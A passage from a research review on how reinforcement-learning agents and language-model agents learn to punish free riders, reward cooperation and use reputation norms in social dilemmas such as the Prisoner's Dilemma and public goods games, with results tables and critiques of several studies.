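Any agent can fire a "punishing beam", which takes 20 points from the agent that fires it and 35 from the agent it hits. If the target is marked, the punisher receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

The agents learned these behaviours in stages. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then learned to avoid the forbidden berry. Without the rule, they never learned to avoid that berry, because the poison took effect too long after they ate it.

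In another version, the game also marked agents that ate one kind of harmless berry. This "silly rule" gave agents more practice at punishing. They ate less poison than under the useful rule alone, and for part of the training the group earned more in total, even though punishments for eating the harmless berry reduced rewards. Some populations with only the useful rule went back to hitting unmarked agents, but none with both rules did.

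The experiment provides evidence that agents can learn to enforce a rule, but little evidence about cooperation. Berries were plentiful and the poison harmed only the agent that ate it, so individual and group interests did not conflict.

The researchers had also decided in advance what counted as an offence. In 2021, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues let agents learn this instead. Each agent trained a classifier on the public record of punishments to predict what the group would disapprove of, and received extra reward for punishing in line with its predictions. But such a group can settle on a useless rule. When Tang and colleagues tested a method of this type in Coins, both agents came to punish every action and never learned to collect coins.

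### Direct and third-party punishment compared

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, compared the two forms of peer punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Populations of five agents went through 2,000 episodes, each with the following steps:

1. Each agent gets a partner for the episode. Depending on the version, the simulation assigns one at random or the agent chooses one by looking at everyone's reputation. The chosen agent cannot refuse.
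2. The partners play a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.
3. The potential punishers see both players' moves and decide whether to punish. Under direct punishment, the partners judge each other. Under third-party punishment, a randomly chosen outsider judges each player.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the partners have played ten rounds.

An agent's reputation rises by 1 when it cooperates and by 2 when it punishes a defector. It falls by 1 when it defects and by 3 when it punishes a cooperator. The agents use deep Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions with a neural network instead of a table. Each agent has separate networks for playing, punishing and, in versions that allow it, choosing partners.

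An agent that punishes another loses 10 points, and its target loses 3. In the first version, an agent that punishes a defector gets 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. In the second, it gets 12 back, for a net gain of 2. Agents in the first version did not learn to punish, and no type of population learned to cooperate, even with reputations and a choice of partners. In the second version, every type of population learned to cooperate. The table compares results for the second version, averaged over 20 runs.

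| Form of punishment | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest | Highest | Common early on, then almost none |
| Third-party | Higher | Lower | Continues to the end |
| Both | Highest | Lowest | Continues, with twice as many opportunities |

The differences in cooperation were small.

Under direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators during roughly the first 140 episodes. If cooperators and defectors are equally likely to be punished, punishment gives nobody a reason to cooperate, just as no fine works when an authority cannot tell them apart. The agents then learned that punishing defectors benefited them, and defectors were common enough to give them plenty of practice. Cooperation rose sharply from about episode 350. By then, the agents had learned to punish only defectors, so punishment became rarer as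 cooperation spread, which left the remaining defectors under less pressure to change.

Under third-party punishment, a larger share of punishments hit defectors early on, and cooperation rose sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors then became rare before every agent had learned to punish accurately. Some agents kept punishing cooperators.

Those mistakes explain how a population can cooperate more and still earn less. Punishing a defector reduces the group's total by 1 point, since the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3, but punishing a cooperator reduces it by 13. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, each additional cooperative move adds only 1 point to the pair's total.

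The ranking by total reward therefore depends heavily on how many points punishers lose when they punish. If they lost 1 point to remove 3 from their target, punishing a cooperator would reduce the group's total by 4 points instead of 13, and third-party punishment might produce the highest total reward.

Choosing partners had a smaller effect, although the agents learned to pick cooperators almost every time. With direct punishment, partner choice increased cooperation somewhat and smoothed out cycles in which free riding grew and then punishment reduced it. With third-party punishment, partner choice slightly slowed the rise of cooperation.

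Language models can also punish unjustly. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), they tended to punish the most conspicuous contributors.

### Who enforces the enforcement

One remedy for second-order free riding is to punish agents that fail to punish. In the example with random partners, an agent loses 1 point by punishing a defector, so an expected fine of more than 1 point for letting a defector off would be enough to make punishing worthwhile. But if imposing this fine also uses up points, agents can keep theirs by leaving the job to others, which makes them third-order free riders. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe a way to stop this regress, in which agents contribute to a common fund before the game. Agents that don't contribute can be identified as free riders even when nobody defects, but someone has to manage the fund.

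Rewarding agents for punishing defectors has had mixed results. It worked in the berry game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it made punishment profitable, but in the more complex games that Tang and colleagues tested, agents often pursued these rewards at the expense of the game. In Schmid and colleagues' design, the reward comes from the target, and some agents collect fines from cooperators. Köster and colleagues and Dasgupta and Musolesi avoid this by having the environment verify each offence. In the profitable version of Dasgupta and Musolesi's game, the environment also supplies most of the reward, since the punisher receives 12 points and the target loses only 3. A real group would need its own way to judge offences and its own source of rewards. The incentive also weakens as cooperation spreads, because agents earn these rewards only when others defect.

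Reputation could in principle replace the payment, if agents choosing partners preferred one that had punished defectors to an equally cooperative one that never punished. In the version of Dasgupta and Musolesi's game where punishing was unprofitable, an agent that punished a defector lost 3 points and improved its reputation by 2, but it could get the same improvement by cooperating twice. Any benefit from being chosen more often would also come only in a later episode, which probably made it hard to learn. The agents choosing partners would also need to know whether each punishment was just, which depends on the group's reputation norm.

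With a central enforcer, no agent has to volunteer to punish others, but the group has to agree on the enforcer and trust it. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that this may be impossible in peer-to-peer networks or where interactions are very fast. Agents can limit the enforcer's discretion by agreeing on penalties beforehand, although they still need someone to collect them.

Tang and colleagues avoid the free-rider problem by not letting agents choose whether to punish. In their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), each agent trains a network to identify the actions by others that would most reduce its reward. The agent then punishes those actions according to a fixed rule. Punishment is more severe for more harmful actions, and less frequent if earlier punishment has not reduced defection.

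In the game used to test APC, five agents could each put 1 point into a pot, which was tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, so it loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a defector δ points, contributing is better when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In simulations, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only if punishing cost the punisher no more than 0.4, while a fine of 0.3 was enough at every cost tested, up to 1.4.

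This condition leaves out what an APC agent loses by punishing, because the agent cannot avoid that loss by refusing to punish. But its developer can remove the rule and leave the punishing to other developers' agents, so the free-rider problem returns among developers. APC also treats harm to the punisher as a sign of defection, so in a pricing market it would presumably punish a competitor for cutting prices.

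### Paying peers to cooperate

Agents can also reward cooperation instead of punishing defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a gift of more than 1 point for cooperating has the same effect as a fine of more than 1 point for defecting. Gifts also transfer points between agents, whereas costly punishment destroys them. But the giver loses points whenever its partner cooperates, while a successful threat of punishment uses up almost no points. Gifts also have their own free-rider problem, since each agent would prefer others to give them. When Schmid and colleagues replaced fines with rewards, learning became less stable, and some reward sizes produced little or no cooperation.

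The right size of a gift depends on the other payoffs, which may change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, compared several methods with this in mind. In one of them, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. When both cooperate, each gains 2x, and when only one does, the defector loses x and the cooperator gains x. With payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if 2 + 2x ≥ 3 − x, and against a defector if x ≥ 1. A token of 1 therefore works, but if all the payoffs grew tenfold, the token would have to be worth 10.

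Altmann and colleagues propose a method without a fixed amount, called DRIVE. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported figure. The first agent adds this difference to the reward it learns from, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. (With several neighbours, only the lowest figure counts.)

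If one agent repeatedly exploits another, the exploiter reports 3 points and its neighbour, which has averaged 0, replies with −3. The exploiter then learns from a reward of 0 and the exploited agent from a reward of 3, so in effect each learns from the other's payoff. Cooperating is now the dominant move, because it gives 2 against a cooperator, where defecting gives 0, and 3 against a defector, where defecting gives 1. Scaling all payoffs up or down by the same factor doesn't change this.

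The experiments used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four players, and Harvest, where 12 agents pick apples that stop growing back if all are picked. With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games. The experiments then changed the size of the rewards during training in four ways. MATE agents cooperated much less in every case except one type of change in Harvest. LIO, in which agents learn how much reward to give each other, withstood the changes only in four-player Coins. DRIVE was barely affected, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero.

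DRIVE relies on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply can penalise an agent unfairly, and that mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again if nobody follows the protocol. They argue that an agent has little to gain from staying silent, but they measure that gain in adjusted rewards. In the game itself, a defector still receives 3 points against a cooperator, so a developer who cares about those points has a reason to leave DRIVE out.

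## Language models that can pay to punish

The reinforcement learners in the previous section had to learn by trial and error what a punishment action does. A language model can read what the action does in the prompt, and its training data probably included accounts of experiments in which people punish free riders. Most tests of whether models use punishment well are based on the public goods game.

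### A Prisoner's Dilemma for many players

In a public goods game, each of N players receives e tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor α, which is larger than 1 but smaller than N, and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. A player who contributes c tokens earns

e − c + α × (everyone's contributions) / N.

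A player gets back only α/N of each token they contribute, so contributing nothing is their best move whatever the others do. But each contributed token becomes α tokens for the group, so everyone earns more if all contribute than if nobody does.

The table shows one round with seven players, 20 tokens each and α = 1.6.

| | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute 20 | 32 | – |
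| Six contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

A player who free rides gains 15.4 tokens and reduces each other player's payoff by 4.6. Suppose every player can then spend 1 token to remove 3 from someone else. If all six contributors punish the free rider, it loses 18 tokens and ends up with 29.4, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. But if only five punish, it loses 15 and ends up with 32.4, so free riding is again better than contributing. The contributor that didn't punish also saves a token, which is the second-order free-rider problem from the previous section.

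### Choosing an institution with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave this game to groups of seven language-model agents for 15 rounds. They adapted it from a 2006 experiment with people by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Each round has three steps:

1. Each agent joins an institution with sanctions or one without. It shares a pool only with the agents that made the same choice.
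2. It decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute.
3. It gets another 20 tokens. In the institution with sanctions, it can spend them on other members. One token of punishment removes 3 from the target, and one token of reward adds 1. Agents keep what they don't spend.

Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if all cooperate fully and none punish, and 40 if all free ride. The agents saw the last five rounds, but the other players' labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation or retaliate against a particular player for earlier rounds. The prompt did not state a goal.

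The researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions (%) | Free riding (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People (2006)** | 18.3 | 92.9 (final rounds) | near 0 at the end | 1.66 |
| **Chat models** | | | | |
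| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 0.08 |
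| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 0.60 |

The other figures are averages of five runs. Every reasoning model contributed less than every chat model. To find out why, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' stated reasons into 15 types. The four chat models mentioned encouraging cooperation in 91.5 percent of their explanations for their contributions, compared with 28.1 percent for o1-mini. About 36 percent of o1-mini's explanations cited equilibrium play and 28 percent cited free riding, which the chat models hardly mentioned. The researchers conclude that better reasoning can lead a model towards the choice that is best for it alone.

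That is plausible for o1-mini, but the explanations add little independent evidence, because an agent that contributes nothing will naturally give reasons for doing so. The results for o3-mini point the other way, since its contributions rose with the amount of reasoning and it never free-rode at medium effort. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the chat and reasoning models differ in many other ways.

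Unlike people, all the models preferred rewards to punishment. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each token of punishment destroys 4, including the one the punisher spends. Without punishment, agents would earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Given its contributions, GPT-4o would have earned 48.2 tokens without punishment, and it earned 48.1, more than any other model. The o3-mini agents at high effort would have earned 47.5 but earned only 37, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

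The threat of punishment does not seem to explain the high contributions. When each token spent on punishment removed only 1 token from the target instead of 3, Llama still contributed 94 percent of its endowment, and o1-mini contributed 31 percent, slightly more than before. Each of these results comes from a single run. Every run also allowed sanctions, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them.

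### The same game with and without punishment

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, from June 2026, includes that comparison. It tested Qwen 2.5 at six sizes in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In the punishment condition, agents saw what the others had contributed and could anonymously assign each of them up to 10 punishment points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

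In an experiment with people, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but the models' contributions fell at every size. The last column gives the extra punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

| Parameters | Final contribution, no punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
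| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Part of the gap arises because, without punishment, people's contributions collapse over the rounds while the models' stay level or rise, so punishment has less room to raise the models' contributions. But even the model that contributed the most could have given more than 4 additional tokens.

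Three of the six models mostly punished the agents that had contributed most, and only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Some people punish contributors too, and free riders often do it to retaliate against those who punished them. The models showed no sign of retaliation, as the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. The 1.5 and 14 billion parameter models mostly punished high contributors even in round one, before any agent had been punished, though the 7 billion parameter model started out punishing low contributors. Small models may have echoed the numbers in the prompt, which listed each member's contribution and asked for a number in return.

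The study also renamed the sanction a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" while keeping the payoffs the same. No label consistently raised or lowered contributions. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed most under "fee" and least under "punishment", and the 32-billion-parameter model did the reverse. The study concludes that the cost of sanctions, rather than their name, depresses contributions.

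A simpler reason may be that the agents didn't know they could be punished, so the threat could not deter them. None of the contribution prompts printed in the paper mentions punishment. If the agents saw no other prompts, they had to infer from lower earnings that someone had punished them.

The paper gives two caveats. The tendency to punish high contributors changed a lot with the wording of the sanction, so that finding needs replication. When the software could not find a number in an agent's reply, it recorded zero, so the models may have punished more than was recorded.

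Punishment also backfired in some other models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), it lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most and were stable in the two that never punished. This is a correlation across a handful of models, and falling contributions could have provoked the punishment.

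### Strategies passed down through generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, asked whether models can develop cooperative norms over time. They used a version of the donation game in which a donor gives away any part of its resources and the recipient gets double. Each run had 12 agents, all using the same model:

1. Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy and starts with 10 units.
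2. The agents play 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. No pair meets twice, so only indirect reciprocity can work. The donor sees the share the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what that partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps.
3. The six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and then write their own.
4. The next generation starts again with 10 units each. A run lasts ten generations.

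Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average final resources rose reliably over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes improved and then collapsed, while GPT-4o declined in all five runs. One of GPT-4o's tenth-generation strategies opened with a donation of 6 percent, and one of Claude's opened with 62 percent.

Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In the successful runs, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 percent on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs some minimum of initial generosity, although five runs is a small sample for locating a threshold.

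Resources compound from round to round, so final wealth exaggerates differences in generosity. Agents finish with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gives everything, but only about 394 if everyone always gives half.

In a second version, donors could also spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units. Gemini's agents punished in 14.3 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65 percent, with little effect on the outcome. Claude's agents became richer on average, and more of their runs succeeded.

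But Claude's agents punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters, a handful of times across all five runs. So few punishments are unlikely to have changed the agents' behavior directly. The threat of punishment may have been enough, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them too. The improvement could also be due to chance, because Claude's runs varied a lot even without punishment.

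### Calculation, memory or prompt

One explanation for these results is that models work out that punishing would leave them with fewer tokens. In the last round, it always does. In earlier rounds, the outcome depends on how the target reacts. In the Qwen game, an agent that spends 3 tokens on punishment with three rounds left breaks even if the target then contributes 2.5 tokens more in each of them, since 0.4 × 2.5 × 3 = 3. If the target contributes 10 tokens more for nine rounds, the punisher gets back 36. An agent that calculated this and cared only about its own tokens would therefore punish free riders early and stop near the end. It would have no reason to punish the biggest contributors, but three of the Qwen models did.

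The Qwen study supports a different explanation, that models fail to link one round to the next. Punishment cannot deter a model that does not connect a loss with what it did in an earlier round. When asked how much it would contribute if the others gave a certain amount, the 32-billion-parameter model adjusted to the others about as much as people do. During the game, however, its contributions did not decline as people's do, and it almost never cut them in the last round, even when the prompt said that the round was the last.

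Newer models seem better at using punishment to sustain cooperation. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, in a five-round public goods game with four players. The option to punish raised contributions by about 7 percent of the endowment in the first round and 35 percent in the last, when the effect was positive for all eight models. In one run without punishment, contributions fell from 46 percent to zero. In the matching run with punishment, they rose to 56 percent in the second round and stayed there without any punishment after the initial one, as we would expect if the threat was credible.

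These agents had personality profiles taken from a survey of real people, so they may have been acting out a result they had learned from the human experiments. That probably doesn't fully explain their behavior, because the same models often failed to reproduce effects they could predict. Across 30 social experiments, the best model scored 0.85 for predicting the direction of an effect and 0.45 for reproducing it, on a scale from −1 to 1.

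The prompt could also be responsible. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), the prompts told some agents to punish defectors, and those agents did so reliably. This shows that models can follow a punishment rule, but it is little evidence of whether they would adopt one themselves. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instruction giving agents their role, the best model's score for reproducing effects ranged from 0.22 to 0.59, depending on the wording.

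Researchers could separate the explanations by placing a model among scripted partners, some of which contribute more after being punished and some of which never change what they contribute. They could then vary the wording and the stated goal.

| If the model | With scripted partners it would | If only the wording changes, it would |
|---|---|---|
| calculates its own payoff | punish those that respond, and stop near the end | behave the same |
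| fails to link rounds | treat both kinds alike | behave much the same |
| takes its cue from the prompt | do what the wording suggests | change its behaviour |

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran similar checks on five recent models, using a game without punishment. Six players pay into a pool to prevent a disaster that would otherwise destroy their savings with a known probability. Four of the models paid in even when that probability was zero. More neutral wording made very little difference. But when the prompt also said that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units under the original prompt to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20.0 to 1.4. Grok 4.20 still contributed about 37 of its 40 units.

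Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, separately from the game, whether contributing or keeping everything would earn more. Three of the five (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) usually answered correctly and gave different answers for low and high risk, yet their contributions hardly differed between the two risk levels. A model that can work out whether punishing would increase its earnings may therefore fail to act on the answer.

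## Reputation among reinforcement learners

In the last two sections, agents that punished defectors lost points each time and so had a reason to stop. Under a reputation system, an agent punishes a defector by refusing to help it, and keeps the points it would have lost by helping. But refusing may damage the agent's own reputation.

Whether reputation leads reinforcement learners to cooperate depends on the norm, which here means only the rule for assigning reputations. Cooperation also needs a matching action rule, which specifies how agents treat partners with each reputation.

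### Why image scoring discourages punishment

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated the simplest norm, image scoring. Each of 100 agents started with a score of 0, gained a point for helping and lost one for refusing. Each agent's strategy was a number k, and the agent helped anyone whose score was at least k. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. In every generation the simulation drew 125 random pairs of donor and recipient, and agents left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations of one run, every agent had k = 0 and so helped anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

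When offspring occasionally mutated, cooperation came and went in cycles, because second-order free riders spread among the discriminating agents and let defectors return.

Image scoring is weak because it treats a justified refusal like any other. Suppose all agents help only those whose last move was to help. A donor that refuses a bad recipient saves c but gets a bad reputation, so its next partner will withhold b. It would lose as much by refusing a good recipient, because its reputation depends only on its own move. A selfish agent therefore never gains by treating good and bad recipients differently, yet defection is unprofitable only if agents do so. Mistakes make this worse. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026), later models showed that image scoring cannot stabilise cooperation once agents sometimes fail to help when they meant to.

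In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) describe a norm that fixes this. Under stern judging, an agent gets a good reputation by helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Refusing a defector then saves the donor c and protects its reputation, so punishment is in the donor's own interest.

Pacheco and colleagues simulated 64 tribes of 64 agents, each tribe with one of 256 possible norms. When two tribes came into conflict, the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging became the dominant norm under every type of conflict they simulated. They argue that it succeeds because every encounter offers one good move and one bad move, and because a single good move restores a lost reputation.

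### Norms and action rules in four bits

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) write each norm as four binary digits. Each digit gives the new reputation, good (1) or bad (0), that an agent receives after one combination of its own move and its partner's reputation. The norm's number is the value of the four digits read in binary.

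| Norm | Defects against bad | Defects against good | Cooperates with bad | Cooperates with good | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Image scoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

*Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) compared all 16 norms of this type in a model where agents copy successful strategies. Only these four produced noticeable cooperation. Stern judging did best at every population size tested, though simple standing matched it in large populations. Shunning did worse because even agents that refused cooperation only to defectors ended up with bad reputations. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021) reports that cooperation under shunning and image scoring usually reaches at most 50 percent, but finds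 that a public body of several judges can raise cooperation under any of the four norms if its size and strictness are right.

Action rules use the same code, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The four digits give the agent's action when the agent and its partner are, in that order, both bad, bad and good, good and bad, and both good. An agent following rule 5 (0101) cooperates only with good partners. Under rule 0 it always defects, and under rule 15 it always cooperates.

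Under norm 9, an agent with a bad reputation that follows rule 5 cooperates with a good partner, and its reputation becomes good. If it then meets a bad partner, it defects and stays good. Apart from errors, an agent that follows rule 5 always has a good reputation after its first move, so a population of such agents cooperates all the time.

### Ten Q-learners that fail to cooperate

Anastassacos and colleagues imposed norm 9 from outside and tested whether agents could learn a suitable action rule. Ten Q-learners played 10,000 episodes, each with 200 random encounters. Cooperating cost 1 point, and the benefit to the partner varied. The discount factor was 0.99, the learning rate was 0.01, and agents picked a random move 10 percent of the time throughout. One reputation in a thousand was assigned wrongly. The researchers measured cooperation over the second half of the episodes and averaged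 it over 20 runs. (The paper describes an agent's state as its opponent's reputation alone, but the agents presumably saw their own as well, since otherwise they could hardly have learned what a good reputation was worth.)

Evolutionary models with the same norm and ten agents predict 70 to 75 percent cooperation when the benefit is five times the cost. The Q-learners cooperated barely more than they did under norm 0, which gives everyone a bad reputation whatever they do. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40 percent.

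The discount factor was far above c/b, so cooperation was an equilibrium. But defection was also an equilibrium, and reputation is uninformative among defectors. Under norm 9, a defector becomes good by refusing to help a bad partner and bad by refusing to help a good one, so about half of a population of defectors is good at any time. An agent that follows rule 5 in such a population helps half its partners, loses c each time it helps, and gets nothing back.

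To see how many agents must follow rule 5 before it pays, suppose that a share x of a large population does so and everyone else always defects. A defector is good only if its last partner was bad, and only defectors are ever bad. If g is the share of defectors that are good,

g = (1 − x)(1 − g), so g = (1 − x)/(2 − x).

Agents using rule 5 receive b from each other and pay c whenever they meet a good partner, so they earn xb − c[x + (1 − x)g] per encounter. Defectors earn xbg, because they receive help only when they happen to be good. The difference between the two simplifies to

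(xb − c)/(2 − x).

Rule 5 therefore earns more than defection only when x > c/b. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, more than a fifth of the population must already follow it. Reputation has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination problem similar to a stag hunt, where cooperating is best only if enough others cooperate.

The learners start on the wrong side of this threshold. As in the two-player experiments, they learn to defect before any partner has learned to reward cooperation. In evolutionary models, a complete strategy such as rule 5 can appear by mutation and spread when others copy it. But a Q-learner has to build the strategy from its own experience, one situation at a time, while nine other agents keep changing their behavior.

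### Seeding and introspection

One remedy is to include some reciprocators in the population. Anastassacos and colleagues fixed some of the ten agents on rule 5 and trained the others for 50,000 episodes at a benefit of 5. Cooperation rose abruptly once 20 percent of the agents were fixed, and the same share was enough in populations of other sizes. This share matches the threshold of c/b, but they did not vary the benefit in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the required share depends on it.

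The learners adopted rule 5 themselves rather than cooperating unconditionally, because under norm 9 an agent that helps a bad partner gets a bad reputation. Under norm 0, the fixed agents made no such difference.

The other remedy, introspection, changes the reward. Each agent learns from a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get by playing against a copy of itself. The agent earns 4 points if it and its copy both cooperate and nothing if both defect, so this part of the reward favours cooperation. The paper's formula and text are inconsistent about which part the weight applies to, and the text gives both 0.6 and 0.8 as the best weight on introspection. When introspection replaced the actual payoff entirely, cooperation was only about 50 percent.

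Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75 percent, even though nearly 90 percent of the agents had learned to discriminate. Some had learned rule 10, the mirror image of rule 5, which cooperates only with bad partners. Under norm 9, agents using rule 10 are always bad and agents using rule 5 are always good, so agents cooperate within their own group and defect against the other. If ten agents split evenly, only four of an agent's nine possible partners belong to its own group, so 44 percent of moves are cooperative.

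Either rule works if everyone uses it. In the model by Santos and colleagues, a population under stern judging spends about half its time in each state and cooperates in both. Because the labels have no inherent meaning, agents need some way to settle on one rule, and fixed agents provide it. With introspection at 0.6, seeding 5 percent of the population with fixed agents was enough for at least 90 percent cooperation.

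### When agents also assign the reputations

So far, an outside authority has applied the norm. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) points out that standard models assume everyone shares a given norm, although experiments show that people's norms vary. In their last experiment, Anastassacos and colleagues had a randomly chosen agent judge both players after each encounter. Judges earned nothing for judging well, so any incentive to do so had to come from later games.

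Without seeding or introspection, the agents learned to defect. Seeding the population by fixing half the agents on rule 5 produced only 30 percent cooperation among the rest. Introspection worked better, but the agents didn't converge on one strategy. Combining the two, with half the agents fixed and an introspection weight of 0.6, raised cooperation to 80 percent.

In 75 percent of cases the successful agents settled on norm 3, image scoring, instead of stern judging. Anastassacos and colleagues call the combination of image scoring and rule 5 a stable equilibrium. This is doubtful, because selfish agents gain nothing by discriminating under image scoring. The fixed agents and the introspective reward probably kept the combination stable. Image scoring may also be easier to learn, because a judge only has to look at what an agent did. Stern judging also depends on the partner's existing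 reputation, which means little until agents have begun to judge consistently.

### Learning to judge the neighbours

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with both fixed agents and a given norm. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), gives each agent two small neural networks, one for playing and one for judging. The main experiments place 400 agents on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that each has four neighbours. Training proceeds as follows:

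1. Each agent sees its own and its neighbours' reputations, and picks one move to play against all four.
2. Each agent sees its neighbours' moves and reputations and rates every neighbour. An agent's reputation, from 0 to 1, is a running average of the ratings it receives.
3. The playing network learns from the agent's payoff multiplied by 0.6 + 0.4P, where P is the agent's reputation.
4. The agents play again with their updated playing networks. The judging network then learns from how well the agent does with each neighbour compared with its average neighbour, minus a penalty for disagreeing with other judges. (As printed, the formula adds up these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the software presumably does something slightly different.)

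In effect, neighbours can penalise a defector by cutting the payoff it learns from by up to 40 percent. The payoffs are R = 1 and P = 0, with T and S varying. At T = 1.3, a defector surrounded by cooperators earns 1.3 per neighbour, but with a reputation of 0 it learns from only 0.78. A cooperator with a perfect reputation learns from the full 1.

At T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, agents that saw only their neighbours' past moves never cooperated. Agents that saw reputations but learned from their ordinary payoffs cooperated 95 percent of the time, and LR2 agents always did. At T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, only LR2 worked, with 98 percent cooperation. Small clusters of LR2 cooperators survived an early wave of defection, then expanded once the agents had learned to give defectors low ratings.

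However, small changes to the game greatly affect cooperation. The table gives cooperation rates in percent for slightly harder versions. In the rows with fixed norms, the researchers supplied the rule for judging.

| | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LR2, four neighbours** | 82 | 55 | 33 | 15 |
| LR2, three neighbours | 97 | 80 | 74 | 65 |
| LR2, eight neighbours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
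| LR2, 10% of agents ignore reputation | 35 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed image scoring | 80 | 53 | 28 | 11 |
| Fixed simple standing | 52 | 47 | 42 | 37 |
| Fixed shunning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed stern judging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Simple standing beat LR2 in the two hardest settings, although Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed norms. LR2 also did only 2 to 5 points better than image scoring, so learning how to judge was only a small improvement on a very simple rule.

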